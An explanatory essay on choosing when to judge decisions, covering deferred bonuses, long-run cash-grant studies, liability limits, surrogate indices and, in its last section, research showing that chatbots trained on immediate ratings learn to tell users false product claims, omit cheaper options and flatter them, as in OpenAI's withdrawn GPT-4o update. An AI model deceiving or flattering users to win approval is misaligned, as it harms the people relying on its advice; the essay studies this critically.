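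The employer interprets the signals with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a record would be after careless work and after careful work. In the economists' version:

score of a record = 1 − (its probability after careless work ÷ its probability after careful work)

A record scores 0 if careful and careless work are equally likely to produce it, and 1 if careless work could never produce it. A negative score suggests carelessness.

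Early success can even be a bad sign. In an example from a 2019 draft of the article, Inderst and Opp describe an employee who can choose a short-term approach, with a 50% chance of success each year, or a long-term one, whose chance of success rises from 33% in the first year to 56% in the second and 70% in the third. If the employer wants the long-term approach, a first-year failure scores +0.25 and a first-year success scores −0.5, so paying for first-year success would reward the wrong choice. A failure followed by a success scores about +0.33.

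Later dates carry more information because the possible scores spread out. If the employee did choose the long-term approach, the average score is 0 at every date, and the best forecast of next year's score is this year's score, which makes the process a martingale. But each record can continue with a better or a worse signal, so the highest possible score rises, in this example from 0.25 after one year to 0.33 after two. It can never fall, because an employer with two years of records can ignore the second year. The whole history therefore can't become less informative, although a single signal, such as a share price, may become noisier with time.

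The economists first assume that the employee is risk-neutral, caring only about average pay, and that the employer can withhold a bonus but can't impose a fine. The cheapest incentive is then to pay only for the record with the highest possible score. If the employee has poor prospects elsewhere, the employer pays everything on the single date when the highest score, discounted for delay, is greatest.

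If the employee has good prospects elsewhere, the whole package must be worth a certain amount, and the employer looks for the cheapest payment dates that are informative enough on average. Using two dates can cost less than using one. Suppose the highest score is 0.2 at first and jumps to 0.8 in year 10, when a patent office rules on an invention. The employer needs an average of 0.5, and waiting costs 5% a year. Paying everything in year 10 costs 1.65 times as much as paying at once. Paying half immediately and half in year 10 gives an average of 0.5 and costs 1.32 times as much. A third date never helps, because some mix of two dates always gives the same average for the same cost or less.

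The answer changes when people dislike risk, as most do. The employer then spreads payments over many dates and many records, and an employee needs a higher score to earn the same amount later. Private equity funds often pay their managers in roughly this way, with a target that rises each year. This version is probably more useful for judging a policy, since few evaluators would want everything to depend on a single perfect record.

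### A toy calculation of the best date

The simplest case in the theory gives a formula for the best date. The rates here are invented, so the results are only illustrations. Suppose careless loans default at a rate of 15% a year and careful ones at 5%. A loan that is still sound after t years then scores 1 − e^(−kt), where k is the difference between the two rates, 0.1 a year. If waiting costs r a year, the value of judging at year t is:

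e^(−rt) × (1 − e^(−kt))

This value is highest when the information is growing, in percentage terms, exactly as fast as the cost of waiting. Solving for t gives:

best date = ln(1 + k/r) ÷ k

| Speed of information (k) | Best date if waiting costs 3% a year | Best date if waiting costs 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 25.5 years | 4.8 years |
| 0.1 | 14.7 years | 4.1 years |
| 0.5 | 5.7 years | 2.5 years |

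When k is 0.1, the patient judge waits about 15 years and has 77% of the information by then, while the impatient judge stops after about four years with 33%. The less information the judge has, the more the bonus must be worth to the officer. If the officer values the effort of careful work at £1,000, the bonus must be worth £3,000 to the officer at the earlier date and £1,300 at the later one.

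The best date to judge a decision is never more than 1/r years after it, however slowly information arrives, where r is the share of its value that a verdict loses with each year of waiting. The limit is 33 years if r is 3% and five years if r is 20%. An institution with a high r will therefore judge policies whose effects emerge slowly at almost the same date as those whose effects emerge quickly, with far less evidence.

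The exact year matters little as long as it is roughly right. For the patient judge, choosing year 10 or year 20 instead of year 15 loses only about 5% of the value, while choosing year 4 loses about 40%.

The theory's most serious omission is the effect of other causes, which obscure the signal. It assumes that the employer knows how probable every record is after each kind of work. Someone judging a thirty-year-old lending policy has to separate its effects from those of recessions, new laws and later managers, and usually can't do so cleanly. A rough correction is to assume that these other causes remove a fixed share of the usable signal each year, and to add that share to r. If the share is 5%, the patient judge's best date moves from about 15 years to about 8.

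The formula also measures only how well a record reveals what somebody did. Someone evaluating a policy usually also wants to know what it caused, which may take longer to learn. The formula also assumes that waiting does the same harm each year. When Sri Lanka's harvests fell in 2021 after the ban on agrochemical imports, waiting another year for evidence would have done far more harm than waiting the year before.

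### One cash grant, judged four times

Uganda's Youth Opportunities Program shows how much the date can matter even when researchers have a good comparison group. In 2008 the government offered grants to poor young adults in the north, which was recovering from an insurgency. People applied in groups of about 22, with a plan to learn a trade such as tailoring or carpentry and buy tools. More groups qualified than the program could fund, so a lottery chose 265 of the 535 eligible groups and left the other 270 as a comparison group. The average grant was $382 a person, about a year's income, and nobody checked how the recipients spent it.

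*The (very) long-run impacts of cash grants during a crisis* (Fiala, Rose and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of four follow-up surveys. The last column below is a rough sum that assumes the gain starts at zero and changes in a straight line between surveys, with no discounting.

| Years after the grant | Gain in monthly earnings, thousands of 2008 shillings | 95% margin of error | Rough total gain so far, per person |
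|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.5 | 6.5 to 22.4 | $100 |
| 4 | 18.2 | 8.6 to 27.7 | $330 |
| 9 | 4.2 | −12.5 to 20.8 | $720 |
| 12 | 12.0 | −1.6 to 25.6 | $890 |

After four years the programme looked like a clear success, but after nine the gain seemed to have gone, because people without grants had found other work and caught up. The recipients had kept what they gained. They still owned more, and more of them worked in skilled trades.

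Looking only at earnings in year 9 would miss most of the benefit. Recipients were earning little more than anyone else by then, but by a rough total, they had gained nearly twice the value of the grant. This total is uncertain because the nine-year estimate is so imprecise, but it is a better guide than year 9 earnings to whether the grant was worth giving.

The apparent collapse in year 9 and recovery in year 12 may be partly noise. Fiala and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the gains in those two years, and the margin of error in year 9 includes the gain measured in year 4. The twelve-year result also just misses the usual 5% standard for significance, and it weakens further when the researchers correct for having tested three outcomes. They argue that this correction is too harsh because they expected any effect on food to come only after an effect on income.

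The pandemic also affected the last result. Researchers interviewed people between July and September 2020, soon after a strict lockdown. Earnings had fallen since 2017 with or without a grant, but they had fallen less among people whose groups had received one. These people may have coped better because they had skilled trades and worked more hours, although the evidence on trades in that year comes from only 194 people. The survey therefore measured how much the grants helped in a crisis, and we don't know what their effect would have been in an ordinary year.

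The verdict also depended on who received the money. After two years, men had gained 19 thousand shillings a month and women only 5 thousand, so the programme looked like a failure for women. After four years, both had gained about 18 thousand. In year 12, men had gained about 17 thousand, while researchers found no clear effect for women. An official who redesigned the programme for men after two years would have acted on a difference that had disappeared by year four, though it may have returned by year 12.

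Fiala, Rose and colleagues accept in *Timing matters* (2025), the published version of the study, that even these results "might not be the last word". Long studies of this kind are rare. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, counts only about 20 randomised studies of aid that have lasted a decade. Researchers are also more likely to return to a programme that looked promising, which could make lasting benefits seem more common than they are. Fiala's group returned after finding almost nothing in year 9, so their study is more informative than another follow-up of a programme already known to work.

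Assigning people by lottery makes the groups in a study alike at the start, but a later policy can still affect the participants and the comparison group differently. Fiala's group cites a Canadian welfare-to-work experiment where this happened. After the new policy, the difference between the groups no longer measured the original programme's effect.

### Where the law stops the clock

Legislators also set dates for judging decisions when they decide how long people can sue. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It covers software, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) points to a passage that treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

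An injured person has three years to sue once they know, or have good reason to know, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation also has an outer limit, normally 10 years after the company put the product on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A company that substantially modifies a product and sells it again starts a new 10-year period.

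The law uses a different date for knowledge. A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It can't defend itself by saying that it never looked. If the manufacturer keeps control of a product after selling it, for example by sending software updates, the test also covers what could have been discovered while that control lasts. Member states may remove the defence, but new exceptions must be limited to particular kinds of product and serve the public interest.

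Under the directive, courts therefore consider harm that emerges after a product's release, up to a cut-off, but only the knowledge available when it was released. A better product arriving later doesn't by itself make the older one defective, which largely rules out one common reason for changing a verdict. A doctor who prefers a new pacemaker in 2035 has no claim against the maker of the old one on that ground alone.

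Politicians bargained over the 25-year limit. The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* describes a proposal to extend the period for injuries that are slow to appear from 15 to 20 years. According to heise's *manufacturers of software and AI soon be liable for their products*, some members of the Parliament wanted up to 30. Any of these limits would exclude some real injuries. If exposure to a product before birth caused breast cancer, as DDT may have done, a woman who fell ill at 45 would be about twenty years too late to claim under the 25-year limit.

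A time limit on claims still makes sense because records disappear, witnesses die, and companies and their insurers need to know when their liability ends. But the limit only determines who can still be made to pay. A product may reach its twenty-fifth year without a successful claim because the harm it causes takes longer than that to appear.

### How long to hold back a banker's bonus

British regulators have changed their minds several times about when to judge bankers. Banks must hold back part of the bonuses of staff who take major risks, so they can cancel it if a decision turns out badly. *CP16/24* (2024), by the Prudential Regulation Authority and Financial Conduct Authority, recounts the history. The rules first required a wait of at least three years. A parliamentary commission then recommended holding back a substantial part of pay for up to ten years, and in 2015 regulators set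 a minimum of seven years for some senior managers. One reason was that a business cycle lasts about five to seven years on average, and a loan made in a boom may not be tested until the next recession.

In October 2025 the regulators cut the minimum to four years for everyone covered, as the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) sets out. They had proposed five for senior managers. The old maximum was longer than seven years, because managers then had to keep their shares for a further 6 to 12 months, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*.

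The regulators had looked at how long banks took to discover that a risk had gone wrong. About 70% of the problems came to light within four years, but fewer than half within three. More than a fifth therefore came to light in the fourth year, so the regulators had good reason to refuse the respondents who asked for a three-year minimum.

Long delays also had a drawback, because banks seem to have responded by raising total pay and shifting more of it into fixed salaries, which they can't cancel when a loan goes bad. A seven-year wait may therefore put less money at risk than a four-year wait. The regulators also wanted to make it easier for British banks to hire from abroad and from other industries.

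The 70% figure is weaker support for four years than it looks. It covers only problems already discovered, so it probably undercounts the slowest ones. It also counts small and ruinous failures equally. The regulators mention well-known cases in which problems took a long time to emerge.

The new rules also let banks release the money gradually. On a bonus of £500,000, a bank must hold back 40%, or £200,000, and it can pay out £50,000 of that each year. After the third payment, only a tenth of the bonus is left to cancel, although more than half of problems have yet to appear. Regulators expect banks to freeze payments during an investigation. Under the 2024 proposals, banks could also demand money back for five to seven years after the award, though recovering money that a banker has already spent is harder than withholding it.

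The decision may still be right, since nobody has shown that the extra three years prevented enough bad lending to outweigh their drawbacks. A bank whose risks take many years to show up, such as one that makes thirty-year loans, has good reason to wait longer than the minimum.

### Rewards for harmful gambles

Some charities and investors have tried to avoid forecasting by paying only after the results are in. In an impact market, as Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* describes it, the founder of a charitable project sells shares to investors. If the project succeeds, the investors profit by selling their shares to a foundation, which never has to guess which projects will work.

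*Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (Ofer and Cotton-Barratt, 2022) identifies a serious flaw in these markets. Shares in a project that did great harm are worth nothing, the same as shares in one that did nothing. Investors therefore gain from good results but can lose only what they invested if the results are bad.

Suppose a project costs $50,000 and has a 10% chance of doing $1 million worth of good and a 90% chance of doing $500,000 worth of harm. On average it does $350,000 more harm than good, even before counting its cost. But its shares are worth $100,000 on average, so investors expect to double their money. Betting against the shares wouldn't help, because $100,000 is a fair price for what the foundation will pay.

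Harm that arrives late has the same effect, even when chance plays no part. In the invented decision whose total falls from +100 in year 10 to −60 in year 50, a funder who pays in year 10 rewards all the early gains. A funder who waited until year 50 would pay nothing, but nobody would be charged for the net harm.

This is also a reason to be cautious about the theory of deferred pay. In Hoffmann and colleagues' basic model, the employee can choose between only two actions, so paying only for the best record does no harm. If the employee could also take a reckless gamble that sometimes produces a perfect record, the same bonus might encourage it.

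One proposed remedy is for foundations to pay no more than a project was expected to be worth beforehand, even if it turned out better. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt that this would be enough. The share price depends on the most generous potential buyer, so one careless foundation can raise it even if all the others keep to the limit. Hindsight bias also makes a gamble that paid off look more sensible than it was, even to a buyer who is trying to be careful.

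Denis Drescher, who was helping to build an impact market, replied in *Going Forward* that prize contests have the same gap between reward and risk and don't routinely cause disasters. His team could also delete dangerous projects from its own market. The potential benefit is large, because if only a tenth of projects succeed, a foundation that looks only at successes has a tenth as many to assess. These points are fair for small, supervised markets with harmless projects, but much less reassuring for research that could start an epidemic, where one bad project could outweigh the benefits of all the rest.

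Readers discussing these posts suggested requiring a deposit that the project loses if it does harm. In the example above, a deposit of about $56,000 would wipe out the investors' expected profit, though it is only a ninth of the harm. Rare disasters are much harder to deter. If a project with the same cost has a 99% chance of earning $1 million and a 1% chance of catastrophe, the deposit would have to be about $94 million. Other readers preferred compulsory insurance, because an insurer that must pay for the harm has a reason to estimate the risk beforehand. Either remedy works only if it lasts until the harm could appear, so someone still has to choose a date.

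### Fixing the dates in advance

An evaluator who chooses the date after seeing the results can often choose the verdict too. A supporter of the Uganda grants could cite year 4 and a critic year 9, and both would be quoting a sound survey. It is better to settle the following points when the decision is made:

1. List the main effects you expect and when each should become visible, and set a date soon after each one. For a pesticide ban, that might mean two years for farmers' costs, ten for birds and fifty for cancers that begin before birth.
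2. Record a forecast for each date, with a range and the alternative you are comparing against. EPA could check the cost of its DDT ban in 1975 because witnesses had put their own estimates on record three years earlier.
3. Decide how to combine the dates. If a programme has no effect at all, four independent tests at the usual 5% level still have about a 19% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. Name one date as the main test, or use the running total.
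4. Keep the later dates even if an early result is excellent or shows nothing, and set aside money for them now.
5. Keep track of the comparison group, and record outside events that could affect it differently, such as a new law or a lockdown.
6. Say what would justify judging early, as the hormone trial did with its limit on breast cancers.
7. Hold back part of any reward until the slowest serious harm could appear, and make sure that somebody will have to pay if it does.
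8. If an important effect will take longer than anyone can wait, choose a surrogate for it now, and set a later date for checking whether the surrogate was any good.

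## Judging early from short-term signs

Officials often have to decide whether to expand a programme years before its main effects appear. A school board that wants its pupils to earn more as adults can't wait until they are thirty, so it looks at test scores. Cancer doctors who want patients to live longer check whether a tumour has shrunk. Test scores and tumour size are surrogates, early measurements used in place of a later outcome.

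When several surrogates conflict, people usually weigh them by instinct. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) provides a formula for combining them. The method works well in some cases, and its assumptions help explain why early signs are badly misleading in others.

### How a surrogate index works

The method needs two sets of data. The first is an experiment in which some people got the programme and others didn't, and which has produced only early measurements so far. The second is a set of older records on other people, showing both their early measurements and their late outcomes. The evaluator then takes three steps:

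1. Use the older records to work out how the early measurements predict the late outcome.
2. Apply that formula to everyone in the experiment. Each person's predicted outcome is their surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average prediction for people without the programme from the average for people with it.

Suppose a city gives out places in a tutoring scheme by lottery and wants to know how the scheme will affect yearly earnings at age 30. Records of earlier pupils give this formula:

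predicted earnings = £10,000 + £100 × maths score + £40 × days attended

| Group | Average maths score | Average days attended | Predicted earnings at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tutoring | 65 | 170 | £23,300 |
| Without tutoring | 60 | 160 | £22,400 |
| Difference | 5 | 10 | £900 |

The predicted effect is £900 a year, of which £500 comes through maths and £400 through attendance.

### Two assumptions

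The first assumption, surrogacy, is that the programme affects the late outcome only through what the early measurements capture. If you already know a pupil's maths score and attendance, learning whether the pupil had tutoring shouldn't change your prediction of the late outcome. The second, comparability, is that the same early measurements predict the same late outcome in the experiment as in the older records.

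W is whether a person had the programme, S is the early measurements, X is what was known about the person beforehand, Y is the late outcome, and P is the data set the person belongs to. The sign ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given".

- Surrogacy: W ⊥ Y | S, X, P = experiment
- Comparability: P ⊥ Y | S, X
- Surrogate index: the average of Y given S, X and P = older records

The experiment must also compare like with like, which a lottery takes care of.

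Suppose tutoring also makes pupils more confident, and the confidence is worth £300 a year that doesn't show up in scores or attendance. The true effect is then £1,200, and surrogacy has failed. It fails in the other direction if the tutors only drilled pupils for the test and the 5 extra points reflect no extra skill, in which case the true effect is £400. Comparability fails if employers pay less for maths by the time these pupils grow up. At £60 a point instead of £100, the true effect is £700.

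An evaluator couldn't detect any of these errors from the two data sets, because the experiment has no late outcomes yet and the older records don't show what tutoring does. Athey and colleagues prove that such data can't test the assumptions.

Measuring more things early reduces the risk of misjudging a decision. In online advertising, for example, people who click on an informative advertisement often want the product, but people who click on clickbait often don't. A formula based on clicks on informative advertisements would therefore wrongly rate clickbait as a success. Adding how long people stayed on the website would probably remove much of the error.

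### Nine years of job training, forecast from eighteen months

In the late 1980s California tested GAIN (Greater Avenues for Independence), a programme to help people on welfare find work. In Riverside County, researchers randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

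Athey and colleagues tried to predict Riverside's later results without using them. They drew on older records of 13,725 people from the GAIN experiments in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in the programme. The early measurements were each quarter's employment, earnings and welfare payments.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect on employment so far (points) | Forecast of the nine-year average (points) |
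|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index forecast an effect of 6.1 points, close to the actual 6.4. Assuming that the early effect would last gave a forecast of 11.7 points, and that method needed more than six years of data to come close to the actual effect. The index was also close on earnings, forecasting a gain of $239 a quarter when the actual gain was $249.

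Forecasting the nine-year average was somewhat easier than it sounds, because the average includes the first six quarters, when about 30% of the total gain occurred. For the remaining seven and a half years, the figures imply a forecast of about 5.0 points against an actual 5.3, which is still impressive.

A more serious problem is that the economists needed the nine-year result to know that six quarters were enough. An evaluator who stopped after two quarters would have forecast about half the true effect. As a partial remedy, someone with eighteen months of data can forecast the third year, check that forecast once the results are in, and then decide how far to trust the forecast for year nine.

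The late results also let the economists test both assumptions. Among Riverside people with the same background and first-quarter record, those in the programme worked 5.2 points more over the nine years, so one quarter of data missed most of the effect. With six quarters, the gap shrank to 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. The comparability assumption did fail, as Riverside people worked about 1.1 points less than people elsewhere with the same first six quarters. The forecast still held up, probably because a gap that affects everyone in Riverside equally disappears when you subtract one group's results from the other's. The failure would have mattered more if an early job had led to lasting work in one county but not in another.

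Much of the forecast's apparent precision comes from assuming surrogacy. Without that assumption, the same six quarters of data are compatible with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

GAIN also shows how early results can favour one kind of programme over another. Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, while the other three counties put more effort into training. Riverside's large early gains made it famous. Hotz, Imbens and Klerman (2006) followed all four counties for nine years and adjusted for differences between the counties' participants. They found that the jobs-first approach did better at first, but training did relatively better in later years.

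Riverside still had the largest average gain in employment over the nine years, as a six-quarter index had correctly predicted. But that average includes the years when Riverside was well ahead, so a welfare department that cares about people's whole working lives has more reason to favour training than the average suggests. Early employment is also a poor sign of what training achieves, because people in class often aren't working.

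### Heart drugs that improved the sign and raised deaths

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors who had many extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats. The FDA had approved both for some patients, and the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them by 1989 (Maloney, 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*).

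That trial was the first proper check of whether suppressing the beats saved lives. Researchers first gave each patient a drug and kept only those whose extra beats it suppressed, so the early sign had improved in every patient before the main comparison began. They then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the result after an average of ten months. Of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, 56 had died, against 22 of the 725 on placebo, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. The final count in Journal Watch was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about 48 extra deaths per thousand patients treated.

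A surrogate index based on extra beats would have predicted that the drugs reduced deaths, when they actually increased them. Older records showed that patients with fewer extra beats lived longer, and the drugs reduced extra beats. Surrogacy failed because the drugs also affected survival in some other way. They can cause dangerous heart rhythms, though the trial didn't establish exactly why patients died. The extra beats may also have been largely a symptom of a damaged heart, and suppressing them wouldn't have repaired the damage.

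Maloney pointed out that beta blockers, another type of heart drug, did improve survival after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to extra beats. A doctor who judged drugs by their effect on extra beats would have favoured two harmful drugs and undervalued a good one.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that some doctors have since wrongly applied the trial's result to people with heart conditions it didn't study. This is also a comparability problem, since a drug that is deadly after a heart attack may be less dangerous in other patients.

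### Children who were too young to measure

Early signs can also miss a large benefit. In the 1990s, the US government's Moving to Opportunity experiment offered vouchers to randomly chosen families in high-poverty housing projects so that they could move to less poor neighbourhoods. *The Impacts of Neighborhoods on Intergenerational Mobility*, a set of research slides, lists early experimental studies, from 2001 to 2011, that found no significant economic benefit from moving to a better area.

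*The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) used tax records to follow the children into adulthood. Those who moved with a voucher before they were 13 had incomes about 31% higher in their mid-twenties than similar children without one. They were also more likely to go to college and less likely to become single parents. Children who moved as teenagers did slightly worse than they would have if they had stayed, perhaps because the move disrupted their lives.

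The earlier studies were right about the people they could measure, but the children with the most to gain had hardly any earnings yet. A child who moved at age four in 1996 was only 19 in 2011. More data on the parents' wages wouldn't have revealed the main economic benefit, because it went to the children.

The researchers behind the slides also had better evidence from outside the experiment. They studied five million people who had moved between US counties and found that each childhood year in a better area improved later outcomes. If that was right, the youngest movers should gain most, so the researchers had good reason to look at them separately.

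Even this success relies on a surrogate, because it uses income at 25 in place of lifetime income. This measure may understate the gain for children who went to college, since graduates' pay tends to rise for longer.

### Testing a surrogate on earlier decisions

The best evidence for a surrogate is that it correctly predicted the late results of similar past decisions. Athey and colleagues want researchers to build a public library of surrogate indices, listing the smallest set of early measurements that matched the late results in several studies. If six quarters of records were enough to predict the late results of many job programmes, an evaluator could judge the next programme from its first six quarters with some confidence.

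Companies can run such tests quickly because they do many experiments and their long run is often only months away. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested an index for a newspaper deciding which subscribers to offer discounts. After the first month, its estimates matched the discounts' actual effect on revenue over 18 months. Choosing discounts by revenue from the first one to six months alone was not detectably better than the newspaper's existing approach.

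*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which covers industry practice, describes a simpler method called an autosurrogate. The evaluator multiplies the early effect on a measure by a conversion factor to estimate the late effect on the same measure. For employment in Riverside, the right factor after six quarters would have been 0.55, but nobody could have known that without an earlier experiment of the same kind.

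Earlier experiments also help with forecast bias from hidden traits, which more records can't fix. A motivated person, for example, may find a job sooner and also be more likely to have one nine years later. The formula then attributes the effect of motivation to the early job, so a programme that simply places people in jobs looks better than it is. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) examines this bias and proposes a modified index to deal with it.

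*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) instead builds the index from many past experiments. The evaluator checks whether the treatments that raised the early measurement most also raised the late outcome most. Because the experiments assigned treatments at random, hidden motivation can't explain the pattern. Comparing heart drugs this way would have warned against judging them by how well they suppressed extra beats, since flecainide suppressed extra beats but raised deaths, while beta blockers saved lives by some other means. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), a collaboration with the delivery company DoorDash, also uses past experiments to estimate long-term effects.

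Tests on public programmes have been less encouraging than those on subscriptions. When researchers tried surrogate indices on nine long-running trials in development economics, the forecasts tended to be too low. Surveys taken soon after a programme probably miss some of the ways it helps people.

### Why a new kind of decision is the hard case

An evaluator can trust an early sign most when it is an early part of the outcome itself, as employment was in GAIN. Even then the trend can change. The Uganda grants had a large effect on earnings after four years, but the effect was hard to detect after nine. An early sign is also safer to use if nobody gains by improving it without improving the outcome. Once a school's funding depends on test scores, teachers have a reason to drill pupils for the test, and scores that used to predict earnings may stop doing so. People's ratings of an AI system's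 answers have the same weakness when developers use them as a target.

A new kind of decision lacks the most useful evidence, a record of similar decisions followed to the end. It may also work in a way no earlier decision did, in which case older records can't show which early measurements matter. People also don't look for early signs of effects they haven't thought of. Health officers who sprayed DDT in 1945 could use the number of dead mosquitoes as an excellent early sign of its effect on malaria, but they had no early sign for the thinning of birds' eggshells, which nobody had foreseen.

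An evaluator who has to judge a new decision early can at least work out how wrong the forecast would have to be to change the verdict. In the tutoring example, suppose the effects not captured by scores and attendance are worth at most £300 a year in either direction. If comparability holds, the true effect is then between £600 and £1,200. The scheme is clearly worthwhile if it costs the equivalent of £400 a year, but at £800 the verdict depends on those unmeasured effects. The £300 limit is itself a judgement, and it should be set high for a new kind of decision.

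If the worst possible effect could appear fairly soon, it is much better to measure it directly in a small group before exposing many people. The heart trial needed about 1,500 patients and ten months to reveal a danger that had gone unnoticed while more than 200,000 people took the drugs. Their doctors could see the extra heartbeats disappear, but when a patient died, they could not easily tell whether the drug or the heart disease was the cause.

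## What happens when AI advice is graded at once

When you rate a chatbot's answer straight away, your rating is a surrogate for how much the advice will help once you have acted on it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the chatbot to earn high ratings. Several groups have compared such early ratings with later measurements, and the two often disagree.

### Why raters reward false hope

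Suppose you want a television with 8K resolution, which gives a very sharp picture, and you ask a shop's chatbot which of three to buy. Set A has 8K and costs $1,860. Set C has it for $1,438. Set B costs $1,010, but the shop doesn't know its resolution. The best advice is to buy C. But a chatbot that tells you B has 8K will probably get a higher rating, because you rate it before the television arrives, when you still think you have saved $428.

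Liang and colleagues tested chatbots on cases like this, and one they had trained on immediate ratings did recommend B. People who rate advice immediately are partly forecasting how it will turn out, and they rely on information from the chatbot to do so. Training can therefore raise ratings either by improving the advice or by making people too optimistic about it.

Their remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), adds a result before the rating:

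1. The chatbot advises a customer, who decides what to buy.
2. Another AI model, the simulator, works out what happens next, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K.
3. The rater sees both the conversation and the result, and then grades the chatbot.

In simplified form, the two kinds of rating are:

immediate rating = expected benefit if the world is as the user believes after the conversation

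hindsight rating = expected benefit if the world is as the simulator describes it

A false claim about set B raises the first rating because it changes what the user believes. It can't raise the second, hindsight rating in the same way, because the simulator doesn't use the chatbot's claims about the products. The conversation affects that rating only through what the user does next.

Simulation also has an advantage over waiting for real results, because a simulator can run the same advice many times so that luck averages out. A single real outcome would count against good advice that happened to turn out badly, like Alice's bus ticket.

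### The simulated shop

The main experiments used an invented shop with ten kinds of product. The chatbot could see every product's features and price, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger AI model played the customers and the raters, comparing 10,000 pairs of conversations for training. In a separate check, the larger model preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 human volunteers in all ten scenarios.

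Liang and colleagues scored the true benefit separately from the ratings. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature scores −1. Otherwise the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying set C would score 1, and buying set A would score 0.77.

The researchers trained the chatbots in two ways. In PPO, the chatbot keeps producing new answers and a reward model scores them. In DPO, the chatbot learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons between answers.

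| Training | Ratings used | Average satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Average true benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | With hindsight | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| PPO | With hindsight from a weaker simulator | 0.49 | +0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | With hindsight | 0.35 | +0.18 |

A satisfaction score of 0.97 is about 4.9 out of 5. A true benefit of −0.71 means at least 71% of these customers bought something without the feature they needed, so on average they would have been better off buying nothing. Anyone choosing between the chatbots by satisfaction alone would have picked the harmful one. The gap was wider with PPO than with DPO. Simulated restaurant and course recommendations showed the same pattern.

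With the partial hindsight in the table, the rater learns only how the chosen product turned out, so a chatbot can still be rated well after leaving out a better option. In one case, two dishwashers had the adjustable racks a customer needed, one at $950 and one at $770. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and got the racks, but the result didn't show that they could have saved $180.

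When the rater had full information, which the researchers call oracle hindsight, satisfaction aligned with true benefit. Nobody has this information outside a simulation, even later, because it includes what would have happened under a different choice.

### Two hundred human shoppers

Liang and colleagues then gave 200 people an imaginary shopping task. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Each person rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product had the required feature, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

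| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate (returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were nearly the same, so they didn't show which chatbot was better. People who gave higher first ratings to the chatbot trained with hindsight also tended to actually benefit more, but the researchers found no such link for the other chatbot. Immediate ratings can therefore be a fair guide to how much a chatbot helps if it gives honest answers, but useless if it has learned to please raters.

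The experiment was artificial in ways that probably made the reversal sharper. Participants had an assigned requirement, spent no money of their own and typically finished in under five minutes. Both chatbots were also versions of the same small model from 2024. But the result is hard to dismiss as outcome bias, since the second rating usually fell because the chatbot had said something false.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

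On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because it flattered people. The update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the launch, the standard test results looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response and later called this "the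 wrong call". In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The case is good evidence that quick approval can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence that waiting would have helped. OpenAI changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. The verdict also reversed within days, before anyone could have measured a lasting effect on users' lives. The expert testers had doubts before the launch, so a different judge at the same early date might have been enough to catch the problem.

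### Ratings from people who acted on the advice

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more serious harm in conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain then worked. They studied what they call disempowerment, in which a person ends up with false beliefs, moral judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. They had AI models classify over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025.

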